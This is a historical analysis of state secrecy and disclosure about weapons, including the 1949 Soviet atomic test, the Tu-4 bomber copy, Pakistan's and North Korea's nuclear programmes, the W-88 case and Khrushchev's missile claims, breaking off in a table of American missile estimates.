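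On 3 September an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska, collecting dust from the air on filters, and technicians found radioactive traces in the dust. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111. Six days later the CIA's director gave Truman a cautious account, *Report of Surveilance* (1949). It listed an atomic explosion in Asia as the first possible cause, but also volcanic activity and gases from the American plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State.

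The Air Force then sent up more flights. The British flew north of Scotland to meet the same mass of air, and the US Navy analysed rainwater from Alaska and Washington, D.C. By 19 September the Air Force's detection office had concluded that between 27 and 30 August the Soviet Union had exploded a plutonium bomb with a uranium tamper (a heavy casing around the core). Scientists at a private company, Tracerlab, and at the Los Alamos laboratory examined the debris separately and agreed that it came from recent nuclear fission.

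The concealment failed because the test left a physical trace that Moscow could not suppress and did not know anyone was looking for. The American network had begun to operate routinely only that spring, and without the American warning the British would not have flown their next sampling mission until 14 September. A test a year earlier might well have stayed secret for longer.

Washington now had its own secret to keep or reveal, because if Truman announced the test, Moscow would learn that the United States could detect one. The notes of his aide George Elsey, filed with the White House's *Statement by the President* (1949), record that the military wanted an immediate release. Truman waited because he wanted to be sure and because Britain was about to devalue the pound, and he thought two shocks at once would be too much. Savage (1949), in *Memorandum by the Executive Secretary of the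 Policy Planning Staff*, adds that the American and British foreign ministers both advised against an announcement at that time. The president's press secretary thought an announcement would dramatize the situation and that Americans had already had enough bad news.

On 23 September Truman told the public that there was evidence of "an atomic explosion" in the Soviet Union "within recent weeks". In the official text (Truman Library, 1949), he said the American people were entitled to this information. Burr (2019), in *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*, gives another reason, that the White House wanted to pre-empt any triumphant announcement from Moscow. The notes by Elsey and Savage explain the delay better than the decision to speak, so they neither confirm nor refute Burr's explanation.

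Truman showed that the United States could detect a test, but he gave no date for the explosion and did not explain how he knew about it. This supports Holmes's point that a state can reveal and conceal at once. Soviet spies at the British Embassy nevertheless found out how the Americans had detected the test.

### The reply from TASS

Moscow was silent for more than 24 hours, according to Time's *Atomic Age the Other Bomb*. Then TASS, the official news agency, issued a statement, which the New Zealand Press Association's *Grave Doubts Held* quotes at length. TASS was "empowered to declare" that Soviet builders were working on hydroelectric stations, mines, canals and roads. It said the work required large-scale blasting "with the latest technical means", which might have drawn attention abroad.

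TASS also recalled Molotov's statement of November 1947. The agency said American scientific circles had been wrong to take it for a bluff, because the Soviet Union already possessed the secret of the atomic weapon that year.

In the passage about construction, TASS neither admitted nor quite denied a test. It did not claim that the explosion Truman had announced was an ordinary one, but it offered a harmless explanation to observers who had noticed something real, which in Bell and Whaley's terms was repackaging. Truman had made this easier by referring to an explosion rather than a bomb and by giving no date for TASS to explain.

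TASS used the story about construction to hide the test and the passage about 1947 to exaggerate Soviet capability. A reader who accepted both would conclude that nothing important had happened in September 1949, since the Soviet Union had been an atomic power for two years and its engineers were only digging canals. The same reader would also suppose that Soviet factories had had two years to build up a stock of bombs. In fact, the country had exploded its only bomb four weeks earlier.

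The TASS statement was vague even about what it claimed. According to the New Zealand Press Association, the Russian text described the Soviet Union as discovering the secret and saying that it "has this weapon in its possession", while the English version used the words "had this weapon at its disposal". The English suggests possession in 1947, but the Russian could mean possession in 1949. The difference may come only from translation, because Russian normally keeps the present tense when reporting past speech. Either way, TASS again used the word "secret", which could mean a design or a weapon.

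Few foreigners accepted either part of the statement. The CIA's *Foreign Radio Reactions to the President's Statement About an Atomic Explosion*, which drew on broadcasts from around the world, found almost unanimous agreement outside the Soviet sphere that the Soviet Union had the bomb. The few commentators who mentioned the 1947 claim discredited it. Well-informed people in Washington told reporters that the Soviet Union could hardly have had a bomb without testing it, and officials insisted that American instruments would have detected an earlier explosion. But the American detection network had not been operating routinely in 1947, so the officials were themselves exaggerating their earlier capability.

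At home the statement had a different purpose, which was to give the public proof of Soviet achievement without mentioning the test. Radio Moscow carried it in more than 40 transmissions without comment, and Soviet newspapers printed it as a routine announcement under a two-column heading. Yet a United Press correspondent saw crowds gather around loudspeakers in Moscow's squares and listen with obvious elation to the news that Soviet scientists had known the secret for nearly two years.

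### From blasting rocks to Stalin's acknowledgement

For the next two years Soviet officials and broadcasters used both stories, depending on the audience. Moscow radio plainly claimed the weapon about a week after TASS had attributed the explosion to construction work. It quoted an article that welcomed "the announcement that Russia has atomic weapons" and declared that TASS had ended the West's atomic blackmail, according to *Soviet Possession of Atom Bomb* (1949), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the *Press*.

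In November the Soviet diplomat Andrei Vyshinsky took up the construction story and went further than TASS. The Grey River Argus' *Soviet's Atomic Explosions to Blow Up Rocks* (1949) reported his claim that Soviet engineers were using atomic energy to carry out large projects and were "blowing up rocks". The Press' *Atom Explosion in Russia* (1949) described a supposed plan to blast a way through mountains and reverse the flow of the rivers Ob and Yenisei. The Soviet Union had set off only one atomic explosion, on a weapons range. Vyshinsky's version allowed Moscow to claim mastery of the atom and still present itself as peaceful.

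By the next test, in 1951, this story had become less convincing. On 3 October Truman's press secretary announced another Soviet atomic explosion and dismissed what he called Soviet pretensions to an exclusively peaceful programme (Short, 1951). Three days later *Pravda* printed an interview in which Stalin confirmed that the country had recently tested a type of atomic bomb and said it would test others. He presented the tests as part of its defence against attack.

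Both times the Soviet government spoke only after an American announcement, so it never chose when observers learned of a test. But by the second occasion, in 1951, Stalin had a small force that might deter an attack if other countries knew about it. Burr puts the Soviet arsenal at a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of that year, with production in quantity from 1953.

### Why Moscow kept quiet

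Burr's collection consists mainly of American documents. For Soviet motives he relies on the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), citing it when he writes that Soviet leaders wanted secrecy to avoid giving the United States an incentive to speed up its own nuclear programme. The fear was reasonable, since the discovery of the test helped to bring about NSC 68, an American government report of April 1950 that called for massive military spending. But this does not prove that the fear drove the decision, and none of the American documents could settle the question.

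Another common explanation is fear of preventive attack. It fits the circumstances, since a state that has just used its only bomb is in danger if a stronger enemy learns that more are coming. It could also explain the change of approach in September. Silence gave the United States no new reason to attack, but it was useless once Truman had spoken, whereas a claim to have had the bomb since 1947 might make an attacker worry about a stockpile. This is an inference from the sequence of events, and Burr cites no document to support it.

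It is also plausible that Stalin kept quiet to protect his spies, since announcing an unexpectedly early success invites questions about how it was achieved. At a closed hearing on 17 October 1949, weeks after the test, Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado wondered how the Soviets could have hit upon the best method without some help. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, credited the high standard of Soviet science. The arrest of the physicist Klaus Fuchs a few months later revealed that espionage was part of the answer. The exchange shows that the test put the spies at some risk, but not that Stalin had kept quiet to protect them.

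Of the possible reasons for keeping the test secret, habit is the best documented as a practice. Steury writes that the Soviet Union stopped open discussion of atomic research when the war began and placed its weapons plants under the Ministry for Internal Affairs. By March 1948, CIA field officers were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out of the country. In such a system, officials needed no special reason to keep a test secret.

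Habit alone, however, does not explain why the same government boasted of a bomb in 1947, when it had none, and said nothing in August 1949, when it had just exploded one. The most likely explanation is that a true announcement was more likely to provoke a response. Washington ignored the 1947 boast, so it did the Soviet Union little harm. An announcement in 1949 would have been much more credible, because American scientists could have checked the date and place of the test against their filters. A holder in this position may bluff freely until it has a capability to protect, and then keep quiet about it.

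Green and Long's two conditions explain Soviet silence about the bomb less well than they explain the secrecy over submarine tracking, because the bomb was not a clandestine capability. The Americans could respond only by building more bombs or attacking first. Both dangers were greatest while the Soviet arsenal was tiny, and the political gain from displaying the bomb would grow with the arsenal. Stalin therefore had a reason to wait, even though he would eventually want the weapon known.

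Burr reports that the bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's plan to invade the South, and quotes the historian Evgueni Bajanov, who found him "more confident of the Communist bloc's strength". Stalin's own knowledge of the test influenced Soviet policy, regardless of what observers made of it.

### What American analysts expected

The first estimate, made in October 1946, was closer to the truth than most later ones. Together, Steury and Burr give the sequence of estimates.

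| Date of estimate | Who made it | When the analysts expected a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | ORE | Some time between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | US atomic intelligence analysts | No earlier than January 1950, in the worst case |
| 15 December 1947 | ORE | Doubtful before 1953, and almost certainly not before 1951 |
| 6 July 1948 | CIA, to Truman | "Remotely possible" by mid-1950, most probably mid-1953 |
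| 23 July 1948 | Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee | By January 1951 |
| July 1949 | Joint committee of US agencies | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | CIA | The same |
| 20 September 1949 | ORE | Most probably mid-1953 |

The analysts expressed likelihood in words, not percentages. They issued their last estimate five days before the test. ORE repeated its estimate of 1953 for the first Soviet bomb three weeks after the explosion, while the Air Force was analysing the debris.

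The Soviet test came about ten months before the earliest date forecast and almost four years before the date considered most probable. At the October hearing, Hillenkoetter said the error was "a few months", until the committee's chairman read out the forecast of mid-1953. Another senator called it a very bad misestimate.

Soviet secrecy caused part of this error. Analysts had hoped to follow the project through scientific papers, but there were none. They had no direct evidence of the uranium deposits in the Urals that the Soviets were mining by 1946, and they did not know what kind of reactor to look for. In a note attached to the estimate of July 1949, a State Department official wrote that there was definite proof of a large programme to make heavy water, one of the materials that can control the reaction in a reactor. If the Soviets relied on heavy water alone, they could not have a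 bomb before mid-1951. There were "not even low grade rumors" of the alternative, graphite, which the Soviets used in the reactor that made the plutonium for the test.

The Soviets also hid the start of their programme. In June 1947 analysts assumed that the Soviets had, at best, just reached the stage the Americans reached in December 1942, a small experimental reactor. The United States had needed about 31 months to get from there to its first test, and 31 months from June 1947 is January 1950, the worst case in the table. Steury argues that American experience was a poor guide to the Soviet timetable because Soviet scientists had stolen information and knew that a bomb would work. But the first Soviet reactor had started up in December 1946. Counted from then, the American timetable leads to the summer of 1949, when the Soviet test took place. One match could be a coincidence, but it suggests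 that not knowing the starting date contributed at least as much to the error in this estimate as using the American timetable.

The analysts also made mistakes that the Soviets did not cause, most clearly about calcium. From late 1946 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium and sending it to the Soviet Union. By January 1947 shipments had reached 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure could be used to separate uranium metal from its ore, and nobody could think of a non-nuclear use for so much of it. In mid-1947 shipping papers showed wagonloads going to a Soviet uranium plant.

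The analysts calculated from these figures that the Soviets could be producing up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month and seemed to be building two plutonium reactors. But they believed, from pre-war geological surveys, that the Soviet Union had only about 2,700 tons of uranium, including ore still in the ground. Production at 60 tons a month would have used that up in less than four years. One of the figures had to be wrong. The analysts kept the geological estimate and concluded that the Soviet programme was going badly.

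Pavel Sudoplatov, a former Soviet intelligence officer, later suggested that Soviet deception had led analysts to believe the country had little uranium. Steury rejects this because the analysts' confidence came from prewar surveys. The Soviets had kept the Ural deposits secret, but they had not planted the mistaken belief. Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained on 29 September 1949 that the estimates had rested entirely on geological reasoning.

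Better uranium figures did not correct the error. By July 1949 the joint committee put Soviet stocks of uranium oxide at 1,325 to 2,150 tons, against 514 tons in the report of June 1947. It also assumed, to be safe, that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably quickly, but it still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. ORE also seems to have given the subject little attention. None of the 80 or so estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet atomic programme.

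After the test the Air Force erred in the other direction, overestimating Soviet capability. In October 1949 its intelligence staff judged that the Soviet Union could deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States with Tu-4 bombers on two-way missions. Burr says this had little to do with the real situation. The Air Force does not seem to have taken the idea from TASS's claim about 1947. It knew of one explosion but could not tell how many bombs the Soviet Union had.

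American secrecy also contributed to the failure. The analysts who estimated when the Soviet Union would have a bomb were not getting what counter-espionage officers had learned about how it was building one. Until at least July 1950, after Fuchs had been arrested, the analysts thought that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project. The documents listed in the CIA's *Venona Part I Documents Illustrating US Response to Soviet Espionage* include an FBI paper on Fuchs dated 26 September 1949 and a February 1950 memorandum about the atomic intelligence committee's failure to receive useful counter-espionage information.

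## When states showed what they had copied or stolen

Stalin hid his first atomic test, but two years earlier he had let foreign officers watch the Tu-4, a copy of the American B-29 Superfortress bomber, fly over Moscow. B-29s had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan. In 1944 three American crews landed B-29s near Vladivostok during operations against Japan. The Soviet Union, which was not yet at war with Japan, eventually let the crews leave through Iran but kept the aircraft.

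Washington had refused every Soviet request for heavy bombers, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*, and the Soviet air force had only about 32 serviceable four-engined bombers. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 exactly. Tupolev's team took a B-29 apart, measured and photographed about 105,000 parts, and divided the work of reproducing them among some 900 factories and institutes. The first copies, called Tu-4s, left the assembly line in 1947.

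### How the number of aircraft gave the copy away

On 3 August 1947 three Tu-4s flew over the Aviation Day parade in Moscow. Western observers assumed they were the three captured B-29s from Vladivostok. Then came the Tu-70, a passenger aircraft that looked very similar. Three captured bombers could not account for four aircraft, so the observers concluded that the Soviet Union was building its own. Warfare History Network reports a fourth bomber before the Tu-70, but Smithsonian magazine and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) both report three.

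The observers were right, and all three bombers were new, but the evidence was weaker than it seemed. Ingenium's *An American in Moscow* explains that the Tu-70 had a new fuselage but used the wings and tail of the B-29 that Tupolev had dismantled. Two of the bombers could have been the two remaining B-29s, so only one had to be new. There was some doubt even about that one, because the Soviets were salvaging parts from a fourth B-29 that had crashed on their territory.

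The display convinced people who had dismissed accurate reports. A German newspaper had first reported the copying in November 1946, but most aviation experts thought the Soviet aircraft industry too backward to copy a B-29. Another clue came that year, when the Soviet government tried to buy B-29 wheels, tyres and brakes.

The flypast revealed nothing about how well the Tu-4 worked. Its engines overheated, its propellers failed, and its landing gear gave constant trouble. Some of these faults came from the original. In CBS News' *Piece By Piece*, the director of the Tupolev museum says the Soviet engines caught fire just as the American ones did. The US Air Force overestimated the bomber's reach in 1949, even though the United States had built and flown the original. According to Smithsonian magazine, the Tu-4 could have threatened Chicago or New York only on a one-way flight.

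The Soviet Union revealed little by showing the Tu-4, because Washington already knew where its B-29s had gone. It had never pressed hard for their return and had kept the matter quiet. Tupolev did nothing to disguise the origin of the design. His team even reproduced a repair patch on the fuselage so that the secret police could not accuse them of departing from Stalin's order.

The display did lead to countermeasures. The United States built new air defences, including Nike missiles and radar-guided guns, in response to the Tu-4 and the jet bombers that followed it. These defences would have made a Soviet attack harder, but they were very expensive. The Soviet Union built about 850 Tu-4s, and the project taught its aircraft industry methods that it used on later designs. By the time the defences were in place, the Soviet Union was replacing the Tu-4 with better bombers.

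### Pakistan's move from denial to tests

Pakistan took more than twenty years to show what it had built from stolen designs. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of URENCO, a British, Dutch and West German company that enriches uranium. Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope uranium-235, while a typical power reactor needs a few per cent and a bomb usually needs about 90%. URENCO raised the proportion by spinning uranium gas in high-speed centrifuges. Khan took centrifuge designs and information about suppliers to Pakistan at the end of 1975, and was soon running an enrichment project at Kahuta, near Islamabad.

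The theft became public long before Pakistan had a bomb. Western newspapers were writing about Khan and Kahuta by 1979, and that April the United States cut off aid because of the enrichment plant. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of attempted espionage, though an appeal court overturned the verdict on a technicality. Pakistan could no longer hide where the centrifuges came from, but it could still conceal its progress with them. Its officials insisted that the programme was peaceful.

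American aid gave Pakistan a strong reason to keep denying that it had a bomb. Washington resumed the aid after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, because it wanted Pakistan's help. In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler Amendment, under which most aid would stop unless the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. A public display would have made certification impossible. The White House, Pakistan's most important observer, also wanted the aid to continue, so it had a reason not to examine Pakistan's nuclear program too closely.

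Public statements by prominent Pakistanis show how the position shifted:

| Date | Speaker | What the speaker said |
|---|---|---|
| February 1984 | A. Q. Khan, in the Pakistani press | Pakistan could enrich uranium |
| 1 March 1987 | Khan, in the London *Observer* | The CIA was right that Pakistan had the bomb |
| March 1987 | President Zia ul-Haq, in *Time* | Pakistan could build a bomb whenever it wished |
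| June 1989 | Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto, to the US Congress | Pakistan neither had a nuclear device nor intended to make one |
| February 1992 | Foreign Secretary Shahryar Khan, to the *Washington Post* | Pakistan had the components for a device |
| August 1994 | Nawaz Sharif, then out of office | Pakistan had the bomb |
| May 1998 | The Pakistani government | Pakistan had carried out six nuclear tests |

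Khan gave his 1987 interview to Kuldip Nayar, an Indian journalist, in late January, while India was holding a huge military exercise called Brasstacks near the border. The interview looks like a warning to India, but the *Observer* did not print it until March, after the two governments had begun to defuse the crisis. That was too late to deter an attack, unless someone had passed the message on privately. Khan then disowned the interview. Whether or not his government had planned it, it was useful because Indian officials could believe Khan while Pakistani diplomats told Washington that the journalist had misrepresented him.

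Zia's statement a few weeks later was more careful. He claimed only that Pakistan could make a bomb, not that it had one. An Indian general would plan for both in much the same way, but under the Pressler Amendment, possessing a bomb would cost Pakistan hundreds of millions of dollars a year in American aid.

In October 1990, with Soviet troops out of Afghanistan, President George H. W. Bush did not issue the certificate, and most of the aid stopped. Pakistani officials then had less to lose by speaking plainly, which may be why the foreign secretary was much franker in 1992 than Bhutto had been in 1989. Pakistan still did not test a weapon, because a test would have brought further sanctions.

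After India announced five nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May 1998, a failure to respond could have looked, both at home and in India, like proof that Pakistan had been bluffing. Pakistan announced five tests on 28 May and another on 30 May. This brought its total to six, the same as India's including its first test in 1974.

The tests proved that Pakistan could make a nuclear explosive, but the announced yields were probably too high. Pakistani accounts put the explosions on 28 May at roughly 40 kilotons in total and the one on 30 May at 12 to 18. Terry Wallace, an American seismologist, estimated 9 to 12 kilotons for the first day and 4 to 6 for the second. Foreign estimates of India's largest test were also well below the Indian claim, so Pakistan may have been trying to match an inflated figure.

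Seismologists estimate the yield of an underground explosion from the strength of its shock waves. Magnitude rises by only about 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, so explosions of 12 and 40 kilotons differ by about 0.4 of a unit. The type of rock can shift the reading by about as much. The number of tests is even harder to check, because distant instruments record several nearly simultaneous explosions as one event. Nobody could fake an explosion, but a government could exaggerate its size or the number of devices with less risk of being caught.

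The tests did not reveal how many weapons Pakistan had or how far Khan had spread the technology. In 2004 he confessed on television to passing it to other countries. His network's customers included Iran, Libya and North Korea.

### North Korea shows a visitor its centrifuges

In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of having a secret programme to enrich uranium, which North Korea denied for most of that decade. In 2009 North Korea announced it had begun enrichment work. On 12 November 2010 officials at the Yongbyon nuclear centre showed a centrifuge hall to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, and two colleagues from Stanford University. Hecker looked down through a window at rows of centrifuges. His hosts said there were 2,000, and that they were making low-enriched uranium for a power reactor.

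Hecker was a shrewd choice of audience because American officials would trust his judgement of the equipment, but as a private visitor he had no right to take measurements or inspect other buildings. He found the claimed number of centrifuges plausible and the control room astonishingly modern, but could not confirm that the centrifuges were running or what level of enrichment they produced.

International inspectors had worked at Yongbyon until April 2009, and the hall was installed after they left. Hecker doubted that anyone could have built and mastered so many centrifuges in that time, so North Korea had probably been working on them elsewhere for years. The display therefore gave observers a minimum estimate of North Korea's capability and good reason to think its actual capability was greater.

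North Korea lost little by showing the centrifuge hall. Washington already suspected the programme and had imposed sanctions, and knowing about the hall gave it no easy technical countermeasure. The main drawback was that an enemy would know where to bomb. In return, North Korea gained a second credible route to bomb material, besides the plutonium from its reactor, and something more to bargain with. In September 2024 it went further and published photographs of its leader, Kim Jong Un, walking among centrifuges.

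### The W-88 document

In 1995 somebody showed the United States evidence that China had obtained American nuclear secrets, and historians still do not know that person's motive. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese Had Details of U.S. Nuclear Missiles*, a Chinese official gave American diplomats a chart and drawings, apparently in Taiwan, and offered to spy for them. The papers included a secret 1988 Chinese document with design information on the W-88, the small and very advanced warhead on American Trident II submarine missiles, and technical information on five other warheads.

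American intelligence was already suspicious. *The China Problem* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1999) reports that Chinese nuclear tests beginning in 1992 had suggested work on smaller, lighter warheads, and that US officials doubted Chinese scientists could have designed them unaided. A House committee led by Christopher Cox later said the papers had "definitely confirmed" the suspicion of theft.

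The CIA decided in 1996 that the man, known as the "walk-in" because he had come uninvited, was working for Chinese intelligence. *China* (Kan, 2000), a report written for Congress, lists the explanations that followed. Beijing may have wanted to make its nuclear forces more credible, so that the United States would hesitate to intervene in a regional crisis. It may have hoped to start a disruptive spy hunt, or to cast suspicion on Chinese students in America so that they would return to China. It may have used real secrets to make the walk-in believable as an agent, or it may simply have made a mistake.

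Deterrence is a plausible motive, but the document was an odd choice for that purpose. It was seven years old, concerned an American warhead, and showed what China had known in 1988 but not that China could build anything. A government that wanted to impress Washington could have chosen something more recent, although an old document had the advantage of revealing nothing about later work.

Later events give the spy-hunt explanation some support. The FBI investigated the Los Alamos laboratory for years and concentrated on one scientist, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and in 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling nuclear information. But the case did not become public until 1999, and Beijing could hardly have foreseen how badly American investigators would handle it.

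A misjudged attempt to plant an agent seems at least as likely. Intelligence services often give double agents some genuine material to win the other side's trust, and a Chinese officer may not have realised how much alarm this document would cause. Air & Space Forces Magazine suggests that the disclosure, if Beijing arranged it, may have been a "colossal misjudgment".

The CIA may also have been wrong about who sent him. Kan mentions that he may have sold the papers for his own benefit, or that a rival of China may have planted them in Taiwan. NDTV's *China's spies are catching up* reports that the FBI later interviewed him in the United States, where he was living, and that he could not explain where the document had come from. A Chinese double agent could have settled in the country he had deceived, but that would be unusual.

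The document also started a dispute about how much China had stolen. The Cox committee reported in 1999 that stolen secrets gave China design information "on a par with our own". The American intelligence agencies agreed that China had obtained secrets by espionage and that these had probably speeded up its work, but they could not tell whether it had acquired blueprints. China had also used published material and its own research, and had not yet deployed any new nuclear weapon. A review panel under former senator Warren Rudman rejected both the claim that China had learned very little and the claim that it had nearly duplicated the W-88.

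In his chapter of *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a critique of the committee's work, the physicist W. K. H. Panofsky argued that the committee's allegations were largely unsupported. He added that even if China fielded a new warhead, nobody could tell how much of it came from theft, published work or Chinese design. Nicholas Rostow, a former lawyer for the committee, replied that nearly all the important findings rested on classified evidence. Outsiders therefore could not settle the argument.

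Panofsky's point applies to most displays of stolen capability. Observers can often judge what a working weapon does, but they can't easily tell how much of it came from theft and how much from the state's own work. The source of a leak can be just as hard to find. One American official told the Los Angeles Times that the W-88 information could have come from thousands of places in the US government, because it also appeared in a classified booklet kept on Navy ships and at Air Force bases. According to NDTV, a later four-year investigation did not establish how China got the design.

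In a July 1999 statement, the Chinese government acknowledged that it had mastered the neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill mainly by radiation. It was responding to press accusations that it had used stolen American data for an experimental neutron bomb tested in 1988. The government denied the theft and argued that a country with atomic and hydrogen bombs would naturally learn to make a neutron bomb by its own efforts.

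If Beijing did send the document, it gained no obvious advantage and suffered a serious political loss. Kan records that Congress reorganised the management of the American weapons laboratories, and the Cox report damaged relations between the two countries. China could keep what it had learned, but it had probably become harder to get more from the same places.

### Showing the effect while hiding the method

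Green and Long illustrate this approach with American stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar. The United States had itself developed stealth, so the would-be thief was the observer.

French intelligence had obtained the Farewell Dossier, which revealed most of what the KGB was gathering on Western technology. American officials could see from it what the Soviets wanted to know, and allegedly fed them false answers. In 1986 a US Air Force officer helped catch a Soviet air attaché who was seeking information on stealth. A CIA official who had helped design the deception later claimed, citing published sources, that the Pentagon had put out misleading information about stealth, space defence and tactical aircraft.

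Green and Long think the false information probably contained enough truth to convince the Soviets that stealth was real, but not enough to help them defeat it. They cite a 1988 CIA assessment, which found that the Soviets could better anticipate the threat but showed no sign of having a system to counter it. This is consistent with a successful deception, but countering stealth was also very hard, and the Soviets might have made just as little progress with accurate information. Or they may have had a project that the CIA did not know about.

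The episode also shows that a state may steal a design that its victim has altered, and not find out until it has spent years building it. Testing the result removes much of this doubt, but may also reveal the theft.

Mahnken discusses stealth within a broader account of how states reveal new weapons. A state can develop a weapon openly, keep it secret to delay rivals' response, or reveal it to provoke them into a wasteful response, an approach he calls selective disclosure. A state can also combine these approaches, as the United States did when it began stealth research openly, then made it secret, and later unveiled the two resulting aircraft, the F-117 and the B-2.

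In a shorter article, Mahnken describes the unveiling of these aircraft as part of a decades-long effort to impose costs on the Soviet Union. Moscow had always spent heavily on air defence, so a bomber that made those defences obsolete might tempt it to spend still more. Mahnken quotes Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, who said in 1987 that American bombers' ability to penetrate Soviet airspace had already made Moscow invest the equivalent of more than $120 billion in air defence. But the United States did not unveil either aircraft until November 1988, so the unveiling cannot have caused that spending. The spending shows that the Soviets were willing to pay for defence against bombers, but it is harder to show that the unveiling made them spend more.

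Mahnken also suggests that a state that repeatedly hides and then reveals weapons can gain a reputation for having more in reserve. A rival may then become cautious about weapons that do not exist. The North Korean hall probably had a similar effect, since anyone who had just learned of one hidden plant had reason to suspect another.

Some of the displays that Mahnken lists looked like accidents. China's J-20 stealth fighter appeared during a visit by the American defense secretary, and in 2015 Russian television showed a drawing of a nuclear torpedo during a report on a meeting. A state can use an apparent accident much as Pakistan could use Khan's interview. Foreign military planners take note of the weapon, while the state's diplomats can say that nobody meant to threaten anyone. But observers may misread the message or miss it.

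### Why successful concealment leaves so little evidence

The most convincing evidence in these cases was evidence that observers could check. Attachés counted aircraft, seismographs recorded the Pakistani explosions, an expert saw the centrifuges, and American officials could compare the W-88 data with their own files. Each display established a minimum capability, but the states showed much less about numbers, reliability and production, which observers had to guess. Pakistan's most doubtful claims were about things that outsiders could not measure well.

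In each of these cases, others already knew or suspected the capability's origins before its holder displayed it. Washington knew about the interned B-29s, the press had exposed Khan's theft, and the United States suspected China before the walk-in appeared. This fits the idea that a thief shows more once exposure can do little further harm. But the pattern may be an illusion created by how such cases come to light.

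Suppose states secretly copied or stole 100 capabilities, displayed 20 and hid 80. All 20 displays become public knowledge. If leaks or spies expose one in ten of the hidden capabilities, the public record contains 28 cases, of which 20, or 71%, are displays. A historian working from that record would conclude that states usually display what they copy or steal, although in this example they hid four in five. The historian would also conclude that hiding always fails, because the record includes only the hidden capabilities that were exposed.

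States can conceal a capability for years. According to Mahnken, an American stealth aircraft called TACIT BLUE flew 135 missions between 1982 and 1985, and the government did not acknowledge it until 1996. Historians know about it because the government chose to disclose it. The public learned of a secret American stealth helicopter, used in the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, because one crashed during the mission.

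A state that stole a capability has less reason to reveal this than a state that developed one in secret, even after the capability is obsolete. Revealing the theft might embarrass former agents or undermine a story of national achievement, and could help the victim find leaks that are still open. Hidden thefts therefore probably appear less often in the historical record than other hidden programmes.

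Archives and memoirs correct this bias only in part. Western historians get much of what they know about the building of the Tu-4 from Leonid Kerber, an engineer on the project, whose account first circulated illegally in the Soviet Union in the early 1970s. Smithsonian magazine drew on newly uncovered archives for the size of the fleet. Such sources tend to appear long after the event or after a government has fallen. No comparable inside account exists for China in 1995 or North Korea in 2010, so outsiders have to infer each government's reasons from what it showed.

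## Khrushchev's missile claims: exaggerating a real but small force

From 1957 to 1961 Nikita Khrushchev, who had led the Soviet Union since the mid-1950s, talked as if it had a great many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The missiles worked, but there were very few of them. Soviet engineers had started after the Second World War with captured German rockets and about 400 German specialists, but the R-7, the first ICBM, was their own design and not a stolen one. Because Khrushchev had no theft to hide, his case shows how exaggeration works on its own.

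### The claims and the missiles behind them

On 21 August 1957 an R-7 missile took off from Tyuratam in Kazakhstan and dropped a dummy warhead about 6,400 km away, according to *Why Gambit and Hexagon?* (Schultz, 2012). TASS announced the test five days later. On 4 October a rocket of the same type launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

Khrushchev then began to talk about missile production. *Soviet Propaganda Treatment of the USSR's Strategic Rocket Capability* (1959), by the U.S. Foreign Broadcast Information Service, collects all his public statements on the subject up to April 1959. Mihalka's *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981* (1982) includes later statements. The test and launcher counts come from *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter.

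| Date | Soviet claim | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 1957 | An ICBM test had succeeded | One successful flight |
| 22 November 1957 | The Soviet Union was the first to produce an ICBM | A second successful flight, and two satellites |
| 14 November 1958 | Production was "successfully set up" | About ten test flights, by the American count |
| January and February 1959 | "Serial" production was first "organized", then "mastered" | 25 test flights by August |
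| November 1959 | The country had stockpiled enough rockets to wipe out all its probable opponents | Four operational launchers by mid-1960 |
| January 1960 | It already had enough | The same four, and still four in mid-1961 |

None of these statements gave a number. In 1960 a Soviet commentary mocked the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, for trying to count Soviet rockets. It said there were "Enough!", a claim nobody could disprove without first agreeing how many rockets were enough.

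The word "serial" was also vague. A Soviet professor visiting the United States in February 1959 explained that serial production was a stage between making prototypes and mass production. A factory that built R-7s in small batches for tests and space launches might have qualified, so Khrushchev's claim may have been narrowly true. The official Soviet translators first translated the Russian word as "serial", then as "volume". An American intelligence estimate later that year quoted the same claim as "mass production".

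The Foreign Broadcast Information Service had explained these shades of meaning in its April report, probably the study that the CIA's missile analysts had requested a month or two earlier. In June the analysts nevertheless wrote a paper that stated as fact that the Soviet Union had begun to mass-produce ICBMs, which was more than Khrushchev had claimed.

His most famous boast, that the Soviet Union was turning out missiles "like sausages", is harder to date. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *High Noon* (2012) quotes it without a date, and it is not among the statements the monitoring service had collected by April 1959.

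### How far the American estimates were out

American intelligence agencies repeatedly estimated the size of the Soviet missile force. They counted launchers, because a missile without one was of little immediate use. The figures below are all for the force in 1961.

| Date of estimate | Most agencies | The US Air Force |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 |
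| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 |
| Later CIA count | 4 | |

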